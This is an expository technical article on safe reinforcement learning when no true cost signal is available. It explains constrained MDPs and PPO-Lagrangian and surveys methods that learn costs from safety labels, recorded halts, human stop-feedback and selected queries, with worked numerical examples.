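# Learning the Cost Function in Safe Reinforcement Learning When No True Cost Signal Is Available

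## What the cost signal does in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a *reward*, a number measuring progress on the task. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and any contiguous part of a trajectory is a *segment*. Training changes the policy to increase its expected total reward.

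In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a *cost* as well as a reward. The cost is often 1 when the agent has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost under a limit. The *true cost* is the quantity the designers want to limit, whether or not anyone can compute it. In a simulator, the designers write the cost function themselves, so they have a *cost oracle*, which gives the true cost at every step. Outside simulators there is often no cost oracle, so they have to use a *learned cost* instead, meaning a model fitted to other evidence such as people's safety labels.

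### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a cost function $c(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps, and a budget $d$. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

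$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$ is the expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]$ is the expected total cost.

The form of the constraint varies slightly between papers. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, requires the inequality to hold from every starting state, while *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averages over the starting states. Experiments also tend to drop the discount. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) counts unsafe steps and sets a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy may be unsafe for up to 2.5 per cent of its steps.

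The budget limits only the average cost per episode, so a single episode can far exceed it. For example, nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 meet a budget of 25 exactly. Other formulations limit the probability of a high-cost episode, or the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, but limiting the expected total is still the common choice.

There is another way to write the expected total cost, and it makes the role of the cost function easier to see. The *occupancy* of a policy, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, is how often the policy visits a state and action, with later visits discounted. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent always enters a certain hazard at steps 10 and 11 and never again, those two visits add $0.99^{10}+0.99^{11}$, or about 1.8, to the occupancy. When states and actions are countable,

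$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The expected cost depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics only through $\rho_\pi$, and on the safety requirement only through $c$. An error in $c$ at a given state therefore matters in proportion to how often the policy visits that state, which changes during training.

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A designer could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the drawback with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

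Ray and colleagues make the same point more formally. Nobody can tell before training which penalty weight will produce a given level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. Unlike a weighted sum, a threshold can express this.

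Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Tomilin and colleagues compared plain subtraction with PPO-Lagrangian, the adjustable-fine method described below, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Subtraction kept the cost under budget on 88 per cent of the tasks at the easiest level, 38 per cent at the middle level and 25 per cent at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian did so on 88, 100 and 100 per cent. It gave up some reward to do this, and earned the most among the methods that stayed within budget in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level.

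Even with constraints, someone still has to write the cost function, and mistakes in it will produce unsafe agents just as mistakes in a reward function do. Ray and colleagues concede that constraints alone do not solve this problem, but argue that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer better than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Most of the work on learned costs can be read as a test of this conjecture.

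### Two recurring test environments

Most experiments on learned costs use simulators where the true cost is available. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has three robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and the four-legged Doggo. The robots move to goals, press buttons or push a box through an arena with hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. By default, any unsafe contact gives a cost of 1, and each episode starts with a new random layout so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium by Ji and colleagues, adds more robots, more realistic camera input, tasks with several agents and tasks that limit a walking robot's speed. Tomilin and colleagues still call it the most widely used benchmark for continuous control in safe reinforcement learning.

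MetaDrive is a driving simulator with adjustable roads and traffic. *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses it in three settings, with traffic densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 on maps of three, five and seven blocks, respectively. In driving benchmarks of this type, the cost usually stays at zero until the moment of collision, so a car heading for a barrier gets no warning from the cost signal.

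### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the standard baseline for solving a CMDP with neural networks. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, the weight on cost in the policy's objective. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right).$$

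If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive and the inner minimisation raises $\lambda$. If the policy stays below its budget, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the objective returns to plain reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

Each round starts with rollouts. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues collect 30,000 steps per round, which makes 30 full episodes, and store the state, action, reward and cost of every step. The algorithm then averages the total cost per episode, compares this estimate $\hat J_C$ with the budget and moves the multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the step in its simplest form:

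$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_C-d)\right).$$

Suppose the 30 episodes contain 1,050 unsafe steps, so that the mean cost is 35 against a budget of 25. Let $\lambda$ stand at 0.50 and take a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, the value in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024). The excess is 10, so the multiplier rises by 0.10 to 0.60. If the next round's mean cost is 22, the multiplier falls by 0.03 to 0.57. (Implementations differ in detail. Some pass the excess through an adaptive optimiser, which changes the size of the step, and some move the multiplier after the policy update instead of before it.)

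The policy update needs more detail than a mean cost. An episode may contain 1,000 actions and 35 unsafe steps, and the algorithm has to find out which actions led to those steps. To do this, it uses a *cost critic*, a neural network that estimates the expected total cost from a given state onwards under the current policy. The algorithm trains the critic to match the cost of the present step plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the cost of a collision spreads back to the states before it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a collision certain to happen in 20 steps adds about 0.82 to the critic's current estimate. A second critic does the same for reward.

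From the two critics the algorithm computes two *advantages*: how much more reward, and how much more cost, an action leads to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It then combines them:

$$A_t = A^R_t-\lambda A^C_t.$$

PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. It also removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from its old value in a single update. For example, a short cut past a hazard might have a reward advantage of 1.1 and a cost advantage of 2. At $\lambda = 0.50$ the combined advantage is $+0.1$, so training encourages the short cut. At $\lambda = 0.60$ it is $-0.1$, so training discourages it. The ten excess unsafe steps per episode have therefore changed what the agent learns about the short cut, although its reward and cost advantages are the same.

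Even with an exact cost at every step, this procedure does not guarantee that the cost stays within budget during training. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it lags behind the policy. The cost must run over budget for a while before the multiplier is high enough, and the multiplier stays high for a while after the cost has come down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the cost and the multiplier can oscillate around their targets for a whole training run, a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper damps these oscillations with terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change.

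The final cost can also miss the budget. On the first constrained Point Goal task, Ji and colleagues report a final cost of 1.50 times the budget for their PPO-Lagrangian and 0.77 times the budget for an older implementation of the same algorithm. These correspond to roughly 38 and 19 unsafe steps per episode. Both implementations had access to the true cost, so when a method with a learned cost exceeds its budget by a similar amount, the learned cost is not necessarily the cause.

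### Three uses of one signal

This procedure uses the same cost signal to train the policy, check whether the constraint holds, and evaluate the finished policy. The signal must meet different requirements for each use.

Training the policy requires a cost signal for individual steps, because the cost critic learns from the cost of each state and action. An accurate total for the episode would help far less. The multiplier update uses only the mean cost per episode, so assigning cost to the wrong step doesn't affect it as long as the total is right. But costs on the wrong scale can move the multiplier in the wrong direction, because it rises or falls depending on whether the mean is above or below a fixed budget.

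Researchers grade a policy after training, on fresh episodes. Tomilin and colleagues run 128 episodes and call a policy safe if its mean cost stays below 25. Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's reward and cost, and also report the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training, because an agent that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage while it was learning. On their 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost budget by 2.6 per cent of the amount that unconstrained PPO did, and earned 24 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward.

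Tetteh and Fleming count the episodes that exceed the cost budget because mean cost can hide how often and how badly a policy exceeds it. On the hardest MetaDrive setting, 39.2 per cent of the episodes of an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded the budget of 25, and 31.6 per cent exceeded four times the budget. They also found that a policy can have a low cost because it does little of the task. On a racing track in Safety Gymnasium, no policy finished even one stage of the route, and the policies with lower cost had mostly driven less far, so cost should be reported with a measure of task progress.

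A learned cost can serve the first two of these uses directly. Using it to grade a policy is more problematic, because the score reflects the same mistakes the learned cost made in training.

### Three ways for the true cost to be missing

"No true cost signal" covers situations that leave the designers in quite different positions.

The cost may exist but be hidden from the learner, as is normal in simulated navigation. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) trains agents in Safety Gymnasium without giving them access to its cost function. A script uses that function to label behaviour as safe or unsafe, in place of a human observer. Because the researchers have the true cost, they can compare their agent with one trained on it and score both exactly. However, the script's consistent verdicts make the test less realistic, since feedback from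 people is often noisy, as the paper notes.

In other cases the cost exists but takes too much computation to evaluate at every step. Detecting a collision takes almost no computation, but deciding whether an overtaking manoeuvre in dense traffic was risky may require taking account of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Chirra and colleagues consider that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation in a detailed simulator. The designers can still compute the exact cost for a sample of trajectories and use them to train a cost function, holding some out if they want to test it.

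Finally, the cost may be defined only by human judgement. Harmful text is the clearest example. Ji and colleagues mention studies in which safe reinforcement learning made language models less toxic, and Ray and colleagues list misleading answers about medical emergencies and recommendations that expose users to psychologically harmful content. One can write such a problem as a CMDP in which the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply and the cost is the reply's harmfulness. But no simulator returns this cost, and more computing power does not help. People have to judge how harmful each reply is, at some expense, and they disagree. A learned cost can be checked only against more human judgements of the same kind.

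These categories overlap. Driving also depends partly on human judgement, since people disagree about what makes a lane change aggressive. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence. A good result with a hidden oracle shows that a method can recover a cost function already written in code, but no such function exists for harmful text.

Without a true cost signal, designers learn a cost from whatever information people or existing models can supply, and this learned cost can go into the same algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for instance, uses the PPO-Lagrangian update above but computes the cost advantage from a learned cost. The main substitutes for the true signal differ in what they leave undetermined.

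| Substitute signal | What the designers obtain | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | A verdict of safe or unsafe on a step, segment or trajectory | Which steps caused an unsafe verdict |
| Pairwise comparisons | A choice of the safer of two items | Where the line between safe and unsafe runs |
| Demonstrations | Trajectories from an expert who respects the constraint | What the expert avoided because of the constraint |
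| Written rules | A sentence or logical formula | Which states and actions break the rule |
| Pretrained models | A score for an image, a state or a text | Whether the score follows the true cost |

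## Learning costs from safe and unsafe labels

Safety labels from an evaluator, either a person or a program, are the most direct substitute for a missing cost signal. If every step had its own label, learning the cost would be ordinary classification. But labelling 1,000 steps one by one is slow, so researchers prefer to collect one label for a whole segment or trajectory. Working out which steps caused an "unsafe" label is then a *credit assignment* problem.

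Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), learns costs from an evaluator's safe and unsafe labels. After each round of rollouts, the evaluator watches some of the new trajectories, cut into segments of $k$ steps, and labels each segment. A classifier fitted to all the labels so far then supplies the costs for the next PPO-Lagrangian update. Chirra and colleagues assume that the budget is known and that every cost is either 0 or 1. The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. They prefer this rule to counting unsafe steps or asking for an overall impression because they expect people to apply it more consistently.

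### From a segment's label to a cost for each step

The labelling rule fixes the form of the likelihood. Let $p(s,a)$ be the model's probability that a state and action are safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so

$$P(\text{segment safe})=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(s_t,a_t).$$

Write $y=1$ for a segment with a safe label and $y=0$ for one with an unsafe label. The log-likelihood of a label is then

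$$y\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}p(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Learning $p$ by maximising this fails on long segments. Suppose the model gives every step a 0.99 chance of being safe. The product is 0.37 over 100 steps and about 0.00004 over 1,000, so at 1,000 steps the model predicts an unsafe label almost with certainty. If the label is indeed unsafe, the gradient is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing about which step was unsafe. When $p$ is so close to 1 that the product is too, the bracket in the second term is almost zero and the gradient becomes very large. Chirra and colleagues measured the gradients in a small experiment and found that they either vanished or exploded.

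RLSF avoids the product by replacing $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$ with $\prod_t\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$. The loss to minimise becomes

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\sum_{t}\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_{t}\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The replacement loss is the standard one for classifying individual steps, with each step given the label of its segment. It treats every step in an unsafe segment as unsafe, which is usually false. It's still usable because the chance that all steps are unsafe can't exceed the chance that at least one is. This makes the new loss an upper bound on the original, so reducing it limits how large the original can be.

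Let $n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)$ be how often a state and action occur in segments with safe and unsafe labels. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

and RLSF assigns a cost of 1 wherever $p^*$ is below one half. An unsafe step can never occur in a segment with a safe label, so its $p^*$ is 0 and it always gets a cost of 1. A safe step may occur in both kinds of segment. Take a safe state that the agent passed through in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones. Its $p^*$ is 0.4, so the learned cost marks it as unsafe, which is a false alarm. States on the approach to a hazard are especially likely to suffer this, and the error may then work as a safety margin, but nobody has chosen how wide the margin is.

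Shorter segments reduce false alarms. Suppose the evaluator cuts the same segments in half, and in 30 of the 60 unsafe ones the violation falls in the half without our state. The counts become 30 unsafe and 70 safe, $p^*$ rises to 0.7, and the false alarm disappears. But the method rules out false alarms altogether only when segments are one step long.

### Does safe under the learned cost mean safe?

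The errors in this derivation all run in one direction. The learned cost $c^*$ can mark a safe step as unsafe but never the reverse, so for any policy $\pi$ the expected total of the learned cost exceeds the true total by

$$J_{c^*}(\pi)-J_C(\pi)=\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{safe}}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\big[n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)>n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The right-hand side is the occupancy of the false alarms. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy within budget under the learned cost is also within budget under the true cost. The algebra is correct, but it relies on three assumptions that are hard to meet outside a table of counts.

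One is full coverage. The formula for $p^*$ is undefined for a state and action that never occur in the labelled data, and there the classifier has to extrapolate. Nothing in the argument makes it extrapolate cautiously. The states that matter most are often the ones with no labels, since a policy in training keeps reaching new places. (There are algorithms with proofs for binary feedback, but Chirra and colleagues note that the one they cite has not been adapted to complex environments.)

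Evaluators must also label each kind of violation correctly most of the time. If an unsafe state appears in 100 segments and an evaluator overlooks it in 30, $p^*$ is 0.3 and the learned cost is still right. If the evaluator overlooks it in 55, $p^*$ is 0.55 and the state gets a cost of 0. Given enough data, occasional mistakes therefore do little harm, but more labels from the same evaluators would not correct the cost of a violation they usually miss.

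The classifier must also fit the counts exactly. RLSF uses a neural network, which gives similar outputs for similar states, so it can label a brief contact with a small obstacle as safe when many safe steps look almost the same. The corollary also assumes a policy that already meets the budget under the learned cost, which PPO-Lagrangian does not always produce.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the guarantee might not apply to any policy. If the evaluator labels every segment unsafe, the learned cost is 1 everywhere, so no policy can meet a small budget.

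### RLSF against a known cost

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF, trained on scripted labels, with PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost. On some tasks the budget was zero, and they measured safety as the percentage of steps with a violation. On others the budget was 35 or 40 per episode. The table shows six of the eleven benchmark tasks. In the Circle tasks the agent circles inside two boundaries, and in Walker2d a walking robot has a speed limit. The known-cost figures come from the best of six runs, while the RLSF figures are means over six runs, so the comparison is somewhat unfavourable to RLSF.

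| Task | Steps per label | Trajectories labelled | Reward: known cost / RLSF | Violations: known cost / RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 / 36.4 | 0.4% / 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 / 9.4 | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 / 2,783 | 0.2% / 0.05% |
| Point Goal (budget 40) | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 / 24.7 | 34.2 / 35.1 |
| Car Goal (budget 40) | 1 | 3,867 | 27.4 / 24.3 | 41.7 / 41.3 |
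| Point Push (budget 35) | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 / 2.7 | 26.1 / 30.5 |

Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF reached about 80 per cent of the performance of the best run with a known cost on 7 of the 11 tasks. It also did better overall than two baselines that imitate trajectories labelled safe and avoid those labelled unsafe, even though the baselines received labels for all of their roughly 10,000 trajectories.

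This success depended on how many steps each label covered, as the steps-per-label column shows. Whole-episode labels worked for position and speed limits, where an agent that breaks the rule tends to keep breaking it. In the Goal and Push tasks, the agent touches a small obstacle for only a moment, and long segments produced many more false alarms and much weaker policies. RLSF needed a label for every step in these tasks, which left no credit-assignment problem to solve. For Point Goal, 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each require nearly 8 million labels, which a script can easily provide but a team of people could not.

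Three simulated driving tasks also needed step-level labels, in their case because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every longer segment would have contained a violation, leaving the classifier without safe examples. With labels on single steps, policies trained with RLSF drove about as safely as those trained with PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost.

The learned cost also carried over to another robot body. Chirra and colleagues trained the cost with the Point robot, leaving out inputs such as the robot's own velocity and acceleration and keeping the sensor readings of obstacles, boundaries and goals. They then froze the cost and used it to train the Doggo robot from scratch. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with the transferred cost and 2.69 with the true one, with violation rates of 0.18 and 0.63 per cent. On the Goal task it earned 1.20 and 1.45, at costs of 37.3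 and 40.9 against a budget of 40. These results give some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs transfer well. But Point earns about 25 on the Goal task, so Doggo had hardly learned it under either cost, and the result doesn't show how well the transferred cost would work for a robot that walks competently.

Because false alarms make the policy too cautious, RLSF can compensate by raising the budget from $d$ to $d+\delta$. Suppose a policy has 8 false alarms per episode and the true budget is 25. Raising the learned budget to 33 permits exactly 25 true violations, but raising it to 40 permits 32. The safety guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the overestimate, which depends on the policy and cannot be computed without the true cost. Larger values of $\delta$ gave better performance on Car Circle, but choosing $\delta$ by performance does not guarantee that the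 policy stays safe.

### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF asks evaluators whether anything unsafe happened at all, which is the wrong question for many activities. A passenger would accept a driver briefly leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road. The passenger can judge whether the whole trip was acceptable even if they cannot state a cost function or a budget. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026; first released in 2025) starts from verdicts of this kind. It assumes that undesirable behaviour adds to a hidden total during an episode, and that the trajectory becomes permanently unacceptable once the total passes a hidden threshold.

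Their estimator is a recurrent neural network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a running summary of it. At step $t$ it gives a probability $\hat P_t$ that the trajectory has not yet become unacceptable. The model forces this probability to stay level or fall, and the cost of a step is the size of the fall on a logarithmic scale:

$$\tilde c_t=-\log\frac{\hat P_t}{\hat P_{t-1}}.$$

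If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.93 and then to 0.31, the two steps have costs of 0.02 and 1.10. Since a step's cost depends on what came before it, the policy and the cost critic also receive the running summary.

Added up over an episode, these costs equal minus the logarithm of the final probability. This allows the designers to do without a budget in cost units. They choose instead a share $q$ of trajectories that should be acceptable, 0.9 in most experiments, and require

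$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log q,$$

where the right-hand side is about 0.105 for $q=0.9$. If the estimator is accurate, any policy that meets this condition also produces acceptable trajectories at least a share $q$ of the time, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The converse fails. Imagine a policy for which 95 per cent of trajectories have a final probability of 1 and the rest have 0.01. Its average is 0.95, comfortably above 0.9, but its expected cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The method would reject this policy although it satisfies the original requirement.

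The estimator's probability is a product over steps, like RLSF's likelihood, and Low and colleagues fit it to the labels without a surrogate loss. They add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities and limit how much any one step can contribute. Although the labels are called "trajectory-level", in most of the main experiments the evaluator judges every 20 steps whether the trajectory so far has become unacceptable, which gives 50 labels per 1,000-step episode. If the label is good at step 20 and bad at step 40, the trajectory must have crossed the threshold between those steps.

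On all 12 simulated tasks, each with a hidden threshold of 25, the final TraCeS policies had a mean true cost below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost, stayed below 25 on 7 tasks, and a simpler baseline that estimates a cost function and a threshold separately did so on 5. A basic difficulty with the baseline is that adding the same constant to the threshold and to every trajectory's total cost leaves all its predictions unchanged. Staying safe often meant less reward for TraCeS. On the HalfCheetah running task, for instance, it earned 2,373, compared with 3,008 for PPO-Lagrangian.

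Training limits the share of unacceptable trajectories, but the results give the mean cost. The mean on the BallRun task was 24.7, which is too close to the threshold to establish that 90 per cent of episodes fell below it.

On eight tasks, RLSF mostly had lower costs than TraCeS, while TraCeS earned more reward on six of them. The comparison has limited value because Low and colleagues trained RLSF on their own labels, under which an episode with 10 unsafe steps counts as acceptable. Segments labeled safe then contain unsafe steps, contrary to an assumption in RLSF's derivation.

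The effect of sparser or noisier labels varied by task. With 1,000 labelled trajectories and a label every 40 steps instead of every 20, the mean cost rose from 22.6 to 29.6 on Walker2d but fell slightly on Ant. With 5,000 trajectories and only one label at the end of each, the cost exceeded the threshold on two of four tasks and reached 50.8 on HalfCheetah. When 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, the cost on Hopper rose from 18.0 to 33.9. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which fits their results on most tasks but not on Hopper.

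They also ran a small study in which a human annotator judged whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled trajectories per run, 66.7 per cent of TraCeS trajectories were free of falls, compared with 50.0 per cent for RLSF and 33.3 per cent for the baseline. The ranking is tentative because there were only three runs per method and the results varied widely. The study is still one of the few in this area with labels that didn't come from a script.

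### Halted episodes in recorded data

Both methods so far collect new labels as the policy changes. Often, though, the designers have only a fixed set of recorded episodes, some of which a safety monitor or supervisor halted when something went wrong, and they can't ask anyone to label behaviour that the recordings don't contain. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of data. Each halted episode ends at its first unsafe step and has a total cost of 1, and every other episode has a total cost of 0.

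The raw label puts the entire cost on the final step, so a cost critic learns little about the earlier steps. Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI) trains a recurrent network to predict the episode's total cost from the part seen so far, then sets each step's cost to the change in the prediction. For example, if the predictions over four steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90 and the episode is then halted, the steps receive costs of 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.45. These add up to 0.90, so RCI adds the missing 0.10 to the last step to bring the total to 1.

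The intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, so the total always matches the label, even when the network predicts badly. Gelo and colleagues infer that redistributing the costs changes neither which policies satisfy the budget nor which policy is optimal. This is correct for undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 60 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.55, so the original and redistributed problems are no longer exactly equivalent.

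The theorem also does not show that the costs end up on the right steps. It would hold equally well if the cost were spread evenly over the episode or assigned entirely to the first step. RCI depends on the network to find the dangerous steps, and the network learns which steps predict a halt rather than which ones cause it. If drivers in the recordings tend to brake hard just before a collision, braking will predict a collision and may be assigned part of the cost. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

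They tested RCI on a highway simulator, where passing within 0.2 units of another vehicle was unsafe, and on a robot arm reaching around a spherical hazard. For each, they recorded 5,000 episodes using policies trained to ignore safety, and an automatic monitor cut each episode off at its first violation. They then trained policies on these recordings with a constrained algorithm for fixed data, which uses a Lagrange multiplier and restricts the policy, without a penalty, to actions resembling the recorded ones. They estimated that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold. On the highway, reward did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained without any constraint ($p=0.35$), but with so few runs this is weak evidence that RCI does not reduce reward.

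In a separate test, the researchers moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps or flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the episodes. Violations rose less under RCI than when they used the raw labels or a classifier that predicts which steps belong to unsafe episodes. But in their experiments they also tried several budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations. Counting violations requires a reliable way to judge new behaviour, which designers with only old recordings don't have.

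Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop labels contain enough information for safe learning from recorded data. In reward learning, however, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as a supplement that cannot yield a reward model without another kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason. It interprets a stop as evidence that the episode up to that point was at least as good as the whole episode would have been. A stop therefore compares a trajectory only with its own beginning, which rules out fewer candidate reward functions than comparing different trajectories does.

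The disagreement is partly about the task. RCI assumes the reward is known and treats each halt as an absolute label that a violation has occurred, which gives more information than a comparison. Even so, two simulated tasks with a monitor that halts at exactly the right step do not show that stop labels are enough in general.

### When people press stop

Human supervisors rarely behave like that monitor. Someone watching a robot roll towards a hazard will try to stop it before it arrives, so the robot may still be in a safe state when they stop it. A method that marks this state as unsafe assigns the cost to the wrong state.

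Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the timing explicitly. The probability that a supervisor stops the agent in state $s$ rises with the cost that the supervisor expects from there on:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big).$$

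Here $\pi$ is the policy the supervisor believes the agent is following, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious the supervisor is. This $\gamma$ can differ from the task's discount factor. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a collision with cost 1 is certain to happen in ten steps. The chance of a stop in the current state is then 10 per cent with $\gamma=0.8$ and 56 per cent with $\gamma=0.98$.

The agent infers costs that would make the observed pattern of stopped and unstopped trajectories likely. Poletti and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of features from the last hidden layer of the agent's critic network, and they estimate the weights by Bayesian inference. The agent then subtracts the estimated cost from its reward, so the method has no separate cost budget.

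An agent was first trained to reach the goal in a Safety Gym arena with one goal and five fixed hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor, each providing 10 pieces of feedback. Afterwards it collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback, and incurred less cost. But the simulated supervisor generated its feedback using exactly the formula that the agent assumed.

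To test whether people also follow the formula, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent in the arena and asked whether and when they would have stopped it. In three of the four videos whose results the paper plots, the typical human stopping time was close to the model's for at least one of the four values of $\gamma$ tried. In the fourth, no value fitted well. Because they could choose the best value separately for each video, the results show that the formula can describe human timing, but not that it can predict it. An agent that assumes the wrong degree of caution will estimate that the danger is too near the stop or too far beyond it.

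### Choosing what to label

Labels from human evaluators cost money, so RLSF requests them only for trajectories that contain something new. It converts each state into a short binary code, with similar states sharing a code, and counts how often each code has occurred in the labelled data. It sends a trajectory to the evaluator only if enough of its states have codes that have not occurred before. The number of requests therefore falls as the agent encounters fewer new states. In a test with three runs, this rule led to better policies after about 1,950 requests than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty did after 2,000.

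Novelty is an imperfect guide to error, though, because the classifier can be wrong about familiar states, which don't count as new. Chirra and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop in the choice of data. The policy visits states whose learned cost is too low and may collect labels that correct the mistake, but it avoids states whose learned cost is too high, so those mistakes persist. They offer this as one reason policies became too cautious when the researchers kept only the labels from roughly the last two rounds.

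TraCeS estimates a mean and a spread for each step's cost, and sends the evaluator the trajectories with the largest spread relative to the mean. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, this kept the mean cost below the threshold of 25 on Hopper (18.0) and BallRun (24.3), whereas random selection exceeded it (31.1 and 30.8). On the other ten tasks, both methods stayed below the threshold, and random selection sometimes had the lower cost.

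All of these rules choose among things the agent has actually done. Before anyone can label a crash, the agent has to crash. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a way around this called ReQueST, in which people label imagined behaviour instead. The system first needs a model of how the environment moves from state to state, which it can learn from random trajectories or from safe demonstrations by an expert. It uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, and the user labels each transition with a reward, low for unsafe ones. A neural network learns to predict these labels. Only once the user is satisfied with its predictions does an agent act in the real environment, planning ahead with the same model of the dynamics. (ReQueST thus learns one reward that includes safety, with no separate cost and no budget.)

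Because the system generates the trajectories itself, it can design them to be informative. Some maximise disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, and others maximise novelty. A third kind maximises predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. A fourth minimises predicted reward, which adds many examples of probably dangerous behaviour to the data. In the Car Racing game, for example, these trajectories show the car leaving the road as fast as it can.

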